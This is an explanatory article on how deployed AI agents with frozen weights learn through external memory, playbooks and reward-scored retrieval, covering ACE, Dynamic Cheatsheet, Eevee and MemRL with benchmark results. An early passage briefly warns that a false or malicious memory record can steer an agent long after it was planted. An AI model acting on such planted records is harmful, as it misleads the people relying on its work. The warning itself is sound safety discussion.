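# Continual learning in deployed AI agents without weight updates

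## What it means for an agent to learn while its weights stay fixed

Continual learning means that a system improves through accumulated experience without losing what it could do before. In machine learning, the term first described neural networks that train on one task after another. Each round of training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Since about 2023, researchers have also used the term for AI agents whose weights never change after release. Such an agent stores what it learns in text, code or other records outside the model, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later tasks. Under the definition in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, an agent learns continually when it uses its interactions and the feedback on them to update the model's weights, the lasting state of the software around the model,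 or both.

An agent here means a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools (a database, a web browser, a payment system) and reading the results before it takes the next step. The model itself is the backbone, and a frozen backbone is one whose weights do not change after deployment. The harness is the ordinary software around the backbone that supplies the standing instructions in the prompt, the tools and any memory. An episode is one attempt at a task, from request to outcome. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment, up to a maximum length.

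Without some form of memory, an agent loses what it learned when a task ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, describes this as the usual arrangement, in which the agent receives a task, works on it, returns an answer and resets. Suppose an agent spends an hour discovering that a company's sales database counts cancelled orders as revenue, and corrects its report. If someone asks for the same report a week later, the agent has the same weights and the same prompt as before, so it has to discover the problem again or it will hand over the inflated figure.

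The reset has an advantage because, when nothing carries over, a designer can judge the safety of each episode on its own by looking at the current prompt and tool calls. That is no longer enough when the agent has memory. Ding and colleagues warn that a false or malicious record from one ordinary session can affect the agent's actions long after whoever planted it has gone.

### Why operators seldom retrain

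Training the model on each new lesson requires a training pipeline, specialised hardware, enough accumulated data, and a wait during which the live system may change (Jaglan and Barnes, 2025, *Continual Learning, Not Training*). Many operators also rent their model through a provider's interface and have no access to its weights.

Training on new material can also damage old abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned various language models on a series of instruction sets and found that they generally forgot earlier abilities. The larger models lost more domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension than the smaller ones. All were small by today's standards, and Luo and colleagues thought that models of 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently,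 because they may need smaller changes to fit a new task.

Editing single facts directly in the weights does not avoid this problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects results showing that models edited with one well-known method, ROME, began to degrade after between 100 and 1,000 consecutive edits, and that even successful edits can harm unrelated abilities. A busy customer-service desk could produce that many corrections in a month.

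This is also why each update requires a new evaluation. An operator's tests for accuracy, safety and compliance apply to one particular set of weights, so the old results no longer hold after an update. The new tests must be broad, because an update can damage behavior unrelated to what it taught. If the update proves bad, no dependable method removes that one lesson and leaves the rest intact. Restoring an earlier copy of the weights also discards every good lesson learned since.

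A note in a file is much easier to manage than a change to the weights. Anyone can read, correct or delete it, and the model stays the same. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) criticises the use of such notes on other grounds and holds that lasting expertise will also need weight changes, but it still calls external storage "the right choice to ship".

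### The learning loop

Suppose an agent checks and pays supplier invoices for a company. It receives an invoice for €4,310 from a haulier, Brandt Logistics, but the purchase order is for €4,000. The agent rejects the invoice because the totals differ. It has not yet learned anything by doing this.

The next morning an accountant overturns the rejection and explains why. Brandt bills its fuel surcharge as a separate line and the purchase orders never include it, so the agent should leave the surcharge out of the comparison. This explanation is the feedback, which could also have come from an error message, a failed test or a second model that grades the work. The source matters. Li and colleagues treat real outcomes and corrections by users as better evidence than an agent's reflections on its own work. A harness can store those reflections and later retrieve them as though they were facts.

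The harness then writes a record, often by having the model condense the episode. The record might read, "Brandt Logistics: leave out the fuel surcharge when comparing an invoice with its order (accountant's correction, 12 March)." The agent loses any detail that no record includes. If the record mentions surcharges but not Brandt, for example, the agent may later approve an improper charge from another supplier. If the harness saves the whole transcript, it keeps every detail, but every later reading takes up more of the context.

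In April, Brandt sends another invoice. Before the model starts work, the harness performs retrieval: it searches the memory store for records that match the request, ranks them and copies the best few into the context. It copies only a few because the context is limited, every token (the unit of text that models process) costs money, and models use long inputs less reliably than short ones.

The model then reads the recorded rule alongside the invoice, subtracts the €310 surcharge and approves the payment. Its weights are the same as in March, so the change in behaviour comes entirely from a change in the input, which is what in-context learning means. April's outcome can then serve as feedback, and the loop starts again.

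Li and colleagues separate four conditions for a stored record to help an agent. The record must survive in the store, reach the context, enter into the model's reasoning and improve the outcome, and meeting one condition does not guarantee the next. They hypothesize that the least reliable of the four limits the whole process. If so, a larger store does not help an agent whose search is poor, and may hurt it by giving the search more to sift through.

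### Where experience can be kept

The invoice rule went into an external store, but a harness can also keep it elsewhere. Li and colleagues classify the options by where the information physically persists.

The simplest place for an agent to keep what it learns is its context. If Brandt's second invoice had arrived in the same session, the accountant's explanation would still have been in the context and the agent would not have needed to search for it. Information in the context takes effect immediately and in full detail. But it is gone when the session ends, and until then old text takes up room the current task may need. Performance can fall well before the context is full, depending on the context's length and where the relevant passage is. Harnesses usually respond by summarising the older parts, which loses whatever the summary leaves out.

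A second possibility is to save the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Suppose the company has a 200-page payments manual. The harness can store the activations from reading it and load them for the next invoice, so the model doesn't have to process the manual again. But saved activations work only with the model that produced them, so an operator who moves to a newer model has to discard them. They also take up a lot of the machine's working memory, and people can't read them or correct individual facts in them.

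An external store can be a folder of notes, a database, a searchable index or a library of code. It outlives the session and can grow without any change to the model, and an operator can inspect and revise each entry. Most of the work comes later, in upkeep. The harness has to search the store, remove outdated entries and track where each entry came from, and all three get harder as entries pile up. Li and colleagues count weights that keep learning after deployment as a fourth place to store what an agent learns, with the drawbacks already described.

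### Stability and plasticity

An external store is appealing partly because it might avoid a long-standing problem with neural networks. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition facts involving one, and then on addition facts involving two. As the network learned the second set, its accuracy on the first collapsed. They called this catastrophic interference, and it was later also called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights encode everything the network has learned, so changing them to fit new material also changes weights that the old answers depended on.

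Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, express the mechanism in a formula. Suppose the weights have settled at a point where the error on old tasks is as low as it can be in that neighbourhood. Let g be the gradient of the error on a new task, that is, the direction in which the new error rises fastest. One small training step moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the step size, and it raises the error on the old tasks by about

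(η²/2) · gᵀHg

where H is a matrix that describes how sharply the old error curves upward in each direction. The damage therefore depends on overlap as well as on size. A step along directions that make no difference to the old tasks does almost no harm, while an equally long step along directions that matter to them can do a great deal.

A learning system has to be plastic enough to learn from significant new events and stable enough not to be disturbed by irrelevant ones. This is the stability–plasticity dilemma, and Stephen Grossberg's 1987 work is a common reference for it. The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) explains that brains face the dilemma because they have to store new memories in the same synapses that hold old ones. It says that many, if not all, memory systems with finite capacity face the dilemma too.

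James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain divides learning between two systems. The hippocampus stores individual events quickly. The neocortex changes slowly, and replay of the stored events lets it absorb general patterns without erasing what it already holds. An agent with a frozen backbone resembles half of this arrangement. Its memory store can record a single event immediately, as the hippocampus does, but its weights, which would correspond to the neocortex, no longer change.

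*Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) defines plasticity and stability in testable terms for agents with external memory. Plasticity is whether the agent replaces an old rule with a valid, lasting update. Stability is whether it keeps an established rule when newer evidence is temporary or applies only to a special case. If Brandt switches in June to orders that include the surcharge, the agent should follow the new rule. If Brandt instead waives the surcharge once, in August, as an apology for a late delivery, the March rule should still apply in September. A harness that always follows the newest record gets the June case right and the September case wrong, and one that always follows the oldest record does the reverse.

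### How an agent forgets when nobody deletes anything

Adding a record to a store does not change the records already there, so the kind of interference McCloskey and Cohen saw cannot occur in the store. A store can also grow almost without limit, but a record affects the agent's behaviour only while it is in the context, which is limited in size.

In one version of the invoice example, the harness gives the model only the three best-matching records for each request. In April the surcharge rule ranks second, behind Brandt's contact details, so the model reads it. Over the summer Brandt sends five small invoices with no surcharge, and after each one the harness writes a note such as "Checked invoice from Brandt Logistics against purchase order, totals matched, paid." In October a large invoice arrives with a surcharge, and the request is "Check invoice from Brandt Logistics against purchase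 order and pay." The five notes match that request almost word for word, so they rank first to fifth, pushing the contact details to sixth and the surcharge rule to seventh. The model reads three of the notes but not the rule, and it rejects the invoice for being €310 above the order, as it did in March.

The rule is still intact in the store, but the agent no longer retrieves it, which Li and colleagues call functional forgetting. If the harness reads three records and the right one ranks second, the harness will still read it after one new record ranks above it, but not after two. Reading seven records would bring the rule back, but only until the next such note arrived, and each extra record takes up context. Merging the five notes into one would move the rule up to third place, so the harness would read it again, but a careless merge can lose an important detail.

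Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, observed the same thing in BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "open the purple door". The agent first worked through 200 mixed tasks (going to things, picking them up, opening doors), and after each one the harness stored about three short insights as separate records. The agent then did 200 tasks that all involved finding an object, which filled the store with nearly identical tips on searching a grid. At the start of each task, the harness read the three records that matched best. On 100 held-out tasks of the first kind, the agent's success rate fell from 75.5% before the second phase to 65.5% after it, below the 70% of an agent with no memory. The original insights were all still in the store, but the harness now tended to retrieve the grid-search tips instead.

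When the harness stored each task's insights as a single bundle, the second phase did not lower its score, but that score was only 65.5% to begin with. Hu and colleagues averaged two runs on a single pair of task types, so differences of a few points mean little, though a ten-point drop is harder to dismiss.

Old records can also get in the way of new learning. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Hu and colleagues had an agent practise putting objects in places and then putting *clean* objects in places. With full transcripts in its store, the agent succeeded on 71.0% of the second kind of task, compared with 80.5% for an agent that started on it with an empty store. The search returned older transcripts that closely matched the new task, but they misled the model because they showed how to fetch an object and put it down without washing it.

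The problem extends to other parts of the harness. Yu and colleagues tested agents whose workflow (the sequence of steps and prompts that the harness runs) was repeatedly rewritten to handle complex customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.1 proposing the changes. Afterward, the agents solved 41.8% of the simple tasks that the workflow had originally handled. When each rewrite had to keep key features of the original workflow, they solved 52.8% of the simple tasks, and their score on the complex tasks rose from 23.9% to 33.4%. The formula about gradients does not strictly apply here, because a workflow written in text and code has no gradient, so the evidence has to come from experiments like this one.

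### Comparing an agent with itself

A growing memory store is poor evidence that an agent is learning. The essay *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* counts any agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment as a continual learner. By that standard, an agent whose harness appends every log to a file qualifies even if the agent's work gets worse. A more demanding test compares the agent with a no-memory baseline, which uses the same model and tools on the same tasks but has its memory wiped between tasks. The gain is the agent's score minus the baseline's, and it can be negative.

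The apparent benefit of earlier experience can depend on the baseline. In Hu and colleagues' grid world, an agent without memory solved 49% of the find-the-object tasks. An agent that learned only from those tasks, with its insights stored separately, solved 32%, and one that had first gone through the mixed tasks solved 47%. The earlier experience therefore looks like a large benefit compared with the agent that learned only from find-the-object tasks, but not compared with the agent without memory.

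An agent's learning is best measured by comparing it with the same model without the learned material. Jaglan and Barnes gave GPT-5-mini written guidance that the larger GPT-5 had distilled from earlier attempts, and tested it on 98 questions about a simulated cyberattack. GPT-5-mini solved 54.1% with the guidance and 33.7% without it. It also beat GPT-5, which solved 48.0%, at about a seventh of the cost, but that comparison is more useful to a buyer than as a measure of learning. Even the gain over unguided GPT-5-mini probably overstates what the agent learned by itself, since the guidance came from a stronger model and concerned the same attack. On a second simulated attack, the unchanged guidance raised success from 28% to 41%, which is better evidence that something general carried over. Within the main run, tokens per question fell by about a third while accuracy hardly changed between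 the early and late questions, so the accumulated guidance seems to have made the agent cheaper to run but not more accurate as it went on.

An agent's gain from memory may not last. Li and colleagues tested Mem0, a memory system for agents, on 50 fixed questions at several points in a stream of training dialogues. After 64 dialogues, the agent scored 7.10 percentage points higher with its memory than with its memory reset. It scored 10.43 points lower with memory after 128 dialogues and 13.93 points lower after 256. Pooling these results with a second set of runs gives an early gain of 3.18 points and a final loss of 11.60. The store never reached its size limit in these runs. Periodically merging records cut its size by about half, but the agent still scored lower with memory at the end.

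## A playbook the agent rewrites in its own prompt: ACE

A harness can keep everything an agent has learned in one document and put the whole document into the context at the start of every task, so that no lesson is left out because a search ranked it too low. But the document has to stay useful as it grows, and the language model that usually edits it can ruin it. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) is a method for editing such a document without losing what is already there. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who call the document a playbook, described the method in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2026. Later systems are often compared with ACE.

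### Reflexion and Dynamic Cheatsheet

The idea of an agent that writes advice to itself goes back at least to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If it fails, a model reads the transcript and writes a short criticism, which the agent reads before trying the same task again. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the evaluator could be a crude rule that triggered a criticism when the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions.

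Using GPT-3, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that retried without criticisms stopped improving after about six rounds. It often believed it was holding an object it had never picked up, and it had no way to notice this mistake on the next try. However, Shinn and colleagues kept at most three criticisms at a time, and each concerned a single task, so the agent had nothing to carry over to other tasks.

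*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) carries lessons from task to task in a memory included in the model's prompt. After the model answers a question, a second call to the model, the curator, receives the old memory, the question and the model's answer, and writes a new memory to replace the old one. The curator isn't given the correct answer, so it has to judge what is worth keeping.

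This worked very well on the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks the player to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt. Early in the sequence it wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, and the curator saved the program, an early example of a stored skill. From then on the model mostly reused the program, and it solved 93% of the puzzles, or 99% in a variant that also retrieves similar earlier puzzles. With the same instructions and an empty memory it solved 19%, so most of the improvement came from what it had stored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept calculating by hand instead of storing a program, and improved only from 12% to 14%.

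The comparison with an empty memory matters more on other tasks. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 50.0% with memory. The better instructions alone raised it to 36.7%, half of the total gain. Small models gained little, and GPT-4o-mini did worse with memory than with a plain prompt on the same problems because it solved too few of them to have good solutions to store.

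### How a rewrite loses the details

Dynamic Cheatsheet's weak point is that its curator rewrites the whole memory, so it has to reproduce every line it does not want to change. This is hard when the memory is long, because language models are much better at reading long texts than at writing them. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote only a remark that the earlier content was preserved, and that remark then replaced the content in memory.

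Zhang and colleagues recorded an extreme case when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps (email, payments, music, files) that an agent operates by writing code. After 60 updates, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent reached with no memory. The researchers call this context collapse. One bad rewrite is enough to cause it, and the model rewrites the memory with every task, so even a 1% chance of collapse per update would add up to about 45% over 60 updates.

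A similar risk arises when a harness summarises a conversation that has outgrown the context, which is called compaction. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 facts about how strongly drug compounds bind to their targets. The model condensed the list by a factor of 36.7, to about 3,000 characters, and was then asked about 20 randomly chosen facts. It got 40% right and said it no longer had the information for the other 60%. With the full list in its context, it had answered every question.

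The test had only twenty questions, and if anything the 60% loss looks too low. A text 36.7 times shorter has room for only about 55 of the 2,000 facts in their original wording. When Zahn and Chana repeated the test at other compression ratios, Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of the questions after twofold compression and none after fivefold. Claude Opus did best of the four models they tried, answering 80% after twofold compression and 15% after tenfold. Lists of unrelated numbers are about the hardest material to summarise, so ordinary conversations should lose less.

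Another of Zahn and Chana's results matters more for learning agents. They scattered 20 unusual project decisions through an 88-turn conversation, such as a limit of seven retries where three is normal. The model retained 91% of the decisions after one round of compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. Its earlier answers had acknowledged missing facts, but here it went back to the usual defaults with full confidence. Most lessons worth storing are exceptions to a default, so an agent that loses one will tend to repeat its original mistake without any sign that something is wrong.

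*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found a similar pattern after three rounds of sixfold compression. General knowledge survived best, at 62.0%, while only 36.3% of corrections to the model's procedures and 31.5% of facts about particular events remained. This happens partly because the summarizer cannot know what later tasks will need. When a model in *MemSIF* (2026) kept only what seemed important at the time of writing, the share of details that could be recovered fell from 82.19% with the raw records to between 43.84% and 50.68%.

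### How ACE adds a lesson

In ACE, the Generator attempts the task with the whole playbook in its prompt. The Reflector then reads the transcript and any available feedback, such as error messages, test results or a correct solution, and works out what went wrong and why. It also tags each entry the Generator used, marking it helpful, harmful or neutral. The Curator compares the Reflector's diagnosis with the playbook and writes only what is missing. Ordinary code merges the new text into the playbook, so no model ever has to reproduce the whole playbook. In the main experiments, the Generator, Reflector and Curator were the same model with different prompts.

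Each playbook entry has an identifier (ctx-00263, for example), counts of how often the Reflector tagged it as helpful and as harmful, and a short text, such as a strategy, a fact about a tool or a warning about a common mistake. Because the Curator writes one or two entries at a time, a bad update affects only those entries. This also takes less compute than regenerating thousands of tokens after every task. The code compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after each addition or when the playbook reaches a maximum length.

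The prompts published by Zhang and colleagues include an example of how a lesson enters the playbook. An agent must add up the money a user has sent to roommates since 1 January. It searches payment descriptions in the Venmo app for words like "rent" and "utilities" and treats the matches as payments to roommates. It gets 79, but the correct total is 1,068.

The Reflector receives the failed test and a correct solution, which looks up the roommates in the phone's contact list. It concludes that the agent took the relationships from the wrong app. The playbook has only basic notes on using the apps, so the Curator adds an entry under "strategies and hard rules" requiring the agent to always identify roommates and other contacts through the Phone app and never guess from payment descriptions or name patterns. The code gives the entry an identifier and counters and appends it.

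Suppose a later task is to split a cable bill among the roommates. The Generator reads the rule before it writes any code, and checks the contact list first. If the payment requests reach the right people, the Reflector can tag the entry as helpful, and ACE's code adds one to the entry's counter. The original mistake concerned a sum of past payments, but the rule also helps with new requests, whereas a Reflexion criticism tied to one task would not.

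ACE leans heavily towards stability, because the only operation in the published Curator prompts is ADD. If the apps changed so that the contact list no longer showed who the roommates are, the Curator could add a new rule, but the old one would remain until the pruning step happened to remove it.

### What ACE gained, and at what cost

The AppWorld experiments ran DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, in ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The scores below average the share of single tasks and the share of whole scenarios (groups of related tasks) completed, on a normal and a harder test set. "Offline" means the method learned from separate training tasks and then stopped. "Online" means it kept learning from each test task after attempting it.

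| Method | How it learned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct alone | no learning | 42.4 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | offline, correct solutions | 46.0 |
| GEPA, which evolves a single prompt | offline, correct solutions | 46.4 |
| ACE | offline, correct solutions | 59.4 |
| ACE | offline, execution feedback only | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | online, execution feedback only | 51.9 |
| ACE, starting with an empty playbook | online, execution feedback only | 56.1 |
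| ACE, starting with a playbook built offline | online, execution feedback only | 59.5 |

ACE's headline 10.6% gain for agents is its average lead, in percentage points, over the worked examples, GEPA and Dynamic Cheatsheet. Its gain over the same agent without a playbook is about 17 points. The lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet shrinks from 7.6 points to 4.2 when ACE starts with an empty playbook instead of one built offline. Dynamic Cheatsheet also completed more whole scenarios than ACE on the normal test set, 58.9% against 53.6%, and ACE's advantage came from the harder tasks.

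Most of ACE's gain seems to come from the small edits. Zhang and colleagues ran it once with full rewrites instead of additions, and it completed 67.3% of the normal tasks, compared with 76.2% with additions and 63.7% with no playbook. Removing the Reflector and the repeated passes over the training tasks had a smaller effect, lowering the average in the table from 59.4 to 55.1.

ACE improved other backbones too. GPT-5.1's score rose from 54.2 to 65.8 on the normal test set, and the smaller GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 34.6 to 42.2 on the full average. ACE also helped outside agent tasks. On FiNER, in which a model labels figures in company filings with one of 139 categories, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.3%. The largest gains were on Formula, a set of financial calculations (67.5% to 85.5%), and DDXPlus, a test of medical diagnosis (75.2% to 90.2%). On a test of database queries, ACE did no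 better than GEPA, scoring within a point of it.

ACE learned faster than GEPA and at lower cost than Dynamic Cheatsheet. Offline learning on AppWorld took ACE about two and a half hours and GEPA fifteen, and online learning on FiNER cost $2.90 with ACE and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet. But the agent has to read the playbook at every step, which adds to the cost of running it. An agent with ACE read about 366,000 input tokens per AppWorld task, compared with about 172,000 without it. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this discount applied to 91.8% of ACE's input and cut its input cost by 82.6%. An agent without a playbook would get the same discount on its own repeated text, so the playbook still adds some cost.

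### When the agent cannot tell whether it was right

On AppWorld, ACE lost only about two points without correct solutions, because code that fails usually produces an error message that the Reflector can learn from. On FiNER, a wrong label looks just like a right one. ACE scored 67.3% there when it learned online without correct labels, below the 70.7% of the model with no playbook, because the Reflector treated wrong answers as correct and wrote lessons from them. Dynamic Cheatsheet fell to 68.3%. On Formula, ACE rose to 78.5% without correct answers, while Dynamic Cheatsheet fell.

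Zhang and colleagues also made the Reflector give harmful advice. Accuracy on FiNER was 66.7% when it did so at every step, again below the model alone, but still 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step. They take this as a sign that ACE tolerates noise. But four out of five reflections in the second run still relied on correct labels, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that gets no feedback on whether its answers are right.

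### When the playbook only grows

Full rewrites can shrink a playbook to nothing, but only adding entries can make it so long that accuracy falls. Zhang and colleagues capped its length, and caps of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens made almost no difference on FiNER. On the same benchmark, *DeepEdu-F* (2026) follows an ACE agent whose Curator could only add entries. Over 1,000 training steps, the playbook grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and ended at 6.85%. By then, the grading software could find no final answer in 71.8% of the outputs, up from 17.6% at the peak. With hundreds of competing rules in its prompt, the model no longer followed the basic instructions.

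A Curator that can also revise, merge and delete would help only if it could identify the bad entries. ACE's counters are poor evidence of which entries those are, because the Reflector can determine that an entry was in use when a task succeeded, but not whether the task would have succeeded without it. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) compares the counters with the measured effect of 81 blocks of playbook text. The rank correlation was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the most harmful blocks had more helpful tags than any others except the most helpful blocks. Whole ACE playbooks scored 51.2 on average, and playbooks cut down by a model's judgement, by similarity to the task or at random scored no better. Cutting by measured effect raised the score to 61.9.

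*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's sequence of generating, reflecting and curating as one possible procedure and has agents evolve the procedure. The resulting playbooks range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. Training was 13.6 times faster than ACE's and needed 4.8 times fewer task attempts.

### One playbook or several

A single playbook also works less well when the tasks are mixed, because every lesson is in the prompt for every task, even when it does not apply. In *EEVEE*, Xu, Liu and Wang (2026) trained ACE on a mixture of science questions, financial formulas, theorem-based problems and programming. With the small Qwen3-4B, ACE averaged 34.92%, below the 41.37% of the model with no learned prompt. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, ACE gained ten points, so the harm depends partly on how well the underlying model performs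 as the Reflector.

Their system, Eevee, keeps several specialised prompts and a router, itself a prompted model, that picks one of them for each task. The router determines which tasks each prompt learns from, so the router and prompts have to learn together, and Eevee alternates between them. It holds the prompts fixed while it revises the router, using tasks where the chosen prompt failed and another would have succeeded. Then it holds the router fixed and improves each prompt on the tasks it receives. Eevee keeps a new prompt only if it beats an empty prompt on held-out tasks, so the learning process includes a no-memory baseline.

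Eevee averaged 51.75% with the small model and 64.07% with the large one, where ACE had reached 49.83%. It used about a fifth of ACE's tokens per question. Xu and colleagues also added up the gains and losses on all four kinds of task as each kind joined the mixture. With all four included, Eevee was 41.53 points ahead of the model with no learned prompt, or about ten points per benchmark, while GEPA was 15.36 points behind and ACE was 18.58 points behind. Routing alone was not enough, since the small model did worse with a router that GPT-5.4 wrote once, with no further learning, than with no learning at all.

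Even Eevee made both models worse at the science questions. One question was to pick the densest of several planets. Without a learned prompt, the model took into account that gravity compresses heavier rocky planets and answered correctly. With one, it reasoned carefully from the formula for density but assumed that planets of the same composition have the same density, and answered incorrectly. Feedback can teach a model how to do a calculation or format an answer, but it does not supply the knowledge a new question needs.

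Eevee needs correct answers and a prepared set of training tasks, which a deployed agent seldom has. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) needs neither. Before each task, a model reads short descriptions of the existing groups of past tasks and either assigns the new task to one of them or starts a new group. Each group has its own memory. The test used 398 mixed tasks, most of them from Continual Learning Bench. On that independent benchmark, ACE had done poorly and a plain history of past attempts had beaten the dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent scored 0.130 with no memory, 0.168 with one shared history and 0.464 with routed memories, out of a maximum of 1. Sorting the tasks by their true source, which the router could not see, gave 0.478, so the router's own groups were nearly as useful.

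## Learning which memories to use: MemRL and JitRL

Most memory systems search by similarity. The harness converts each stored record and each new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and copies the closest records into the context. The search takes no account of whether a record has ever helped, so in Hu and colleagues' household experiment, the transcripts without the washing step would still come up after ten failures.

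In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. This usually means adjusting a neural network's weights, but a harness can leave the language model frozen and apply the rewards to its memory instead. MemRL, Memento and CASCADE use rewards to learn which records the model should read, while JitRL uses them to change how likely the model is to take each possible next action.

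### How MemRL scores a record

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores each experience as a triplet (z, e, Q). The intent z is the embedding of the request the agent was working on. The experience e is the text the model will read later. After a success, this is a short script of the main steps plus the transcript, and after a failure, it is a reflection on what went wrong. The utility Q is a numerical estimate of how well tasks turn out when the model has read this record.

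They describe the agent's behaviour with the formula

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(m | s, M) · p(a | s, m)

where s is the request, M is the memory store, and the sum runs over every record m in the store. The first factor, μ, is the probability that the harness retrieves record m. The other, p, is the probability that the model gives answer a after reading m. Because the model is frozen, p cannot change, so all the learning happens in μ. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the request is the state, retrieving a record is the action, and the result of the task provides the reward. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, had introduced this formulation, which they call a memory-based Markov decision process.

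After each task, the harness updates the utility of every record it placed in the context:

Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, which was 0.3 in all the experiments, so each update moves the utility 30% of the way towards the latest reward. Suppose a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and a record has a utility of 0.5. After a success, its utility rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65. If the next task fails, it drops to 0.65 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.65) = 0.455. New records start at 0, so a first success brings them to 0.3.

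Each update multiplies the weight of all earlier rewards by 0.7, so the last five rewards make up 83% of the utility. This helps when a rule stops being true, because a few failures are enough to demote it. But the utility does not reflect how much evidence it is based on. A record that has reached nearly 1 after a hundred successes falls to about 0.49 after two failures, even if the failures had nothing to do with it. A plain average over all 102 tasks would still be 0.98. MemRL's rule errs towards plasticity, unlike ACE, which errs towards stability because it only adds entries.

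Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected utility converges to the average reward of the tasks in which the model reads the record. The proof assumes a frozen model and a fixed mix of tasks, though the mix is rarely fixed for a deployed agent. Even when both assumptions hold, the utility keeps fluctuating, with a variance of up to α/(2 − α) times that of the reward. For a record that accompanies success half the time, the standard deviation is up to about 0.21, so small differences in utility mean little.

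### Filtering, then ranking

MemRL does not retrieve by utility alone, since a record that was very useful for database queries would then turn up in requests about invoices. It first collects the k₁ records most similar to the request, ignoring any below a minimum similarity. If no record qualifies, the model works without memory. The harness then ranks the candidates by

score = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · utility

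and puts the best k₂ into the context. Before adding the two numbers, it converts each into a z-score, which is its distance from the candidates' average measured in standard deviations. The weight λ was 0.5.

Suppose the invoice agent receives a Brandt invoice with a fuel surcharge, and four records pass the filter. Two are notes about invoices whose totals matched. Their utilities are low because, after reading these notes, the agent wrongly rejected several surcharge invoices.

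| Record | Similarity | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note: totals matched, paid | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Another such note | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Brandt's contact details | 0.82 | 0.2 | −0.60 |
| Rule about the surcharge | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The rule ranks last by similarity alone but first by the combined score. However, utility can only help a record that passes the filter. In the earlier example of functional forgetting, the rule had fallen to seventh place by similarity. A filter that kept ten candidates, as MemRL's did for coding, operating-system and database tasks, would have kept the rule, but one that kept five, as in the household tasks, would have dropped it regardless of its utility.

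### What MemRL gained

Zhang and colleagues ran their agent ten times through the same tasks from five sources: BigCodeBench (programming with software libraries), operating-system tasks and database tasks from Lifelong Agent Bench, the ALFWorld household simulation, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. For all but the exam, they then froze the memory and tested the agent on new tasks. The strongest competitor was MemP, which distils past successes into reusable procedures. The table gives average success rates in percent.

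| Method | Final pass | Solved at least once in ten passes | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 63.1 | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| Similarity search | 67.9 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| MemP | 73.6 | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| MemRL | 77.2 | 79.8 | 79.4 |

The headline gain of 3.8 points is MemRL's lead over MemP in the middle column. The no-memory figure in that column, which comes from ten independent attempts at each task, is higher than the similarity search figure, perhaps because an agent that reads its old attempts tends to repeat them.

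The new tasks are a better test of learning. On them, MemRL scored 8.5 points above the agent with no memory, but plain similarity search accounted for 5.6 of those points, so the learned utilities added about three. The test sets were also small. Of 150 new operating-system tasks, MemRL solved 112, MemP 108 and similarity search 107. On BigCodeBench, MemRL gained 11 points on problems the agent had practised but only 2.3 on new ones.

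The difference was larger with a weaker underlying model. GPT-4o-mini completed 31.4% of new ALFWorld tasks both without memory and with MemP, and 45.7% with MemRL.

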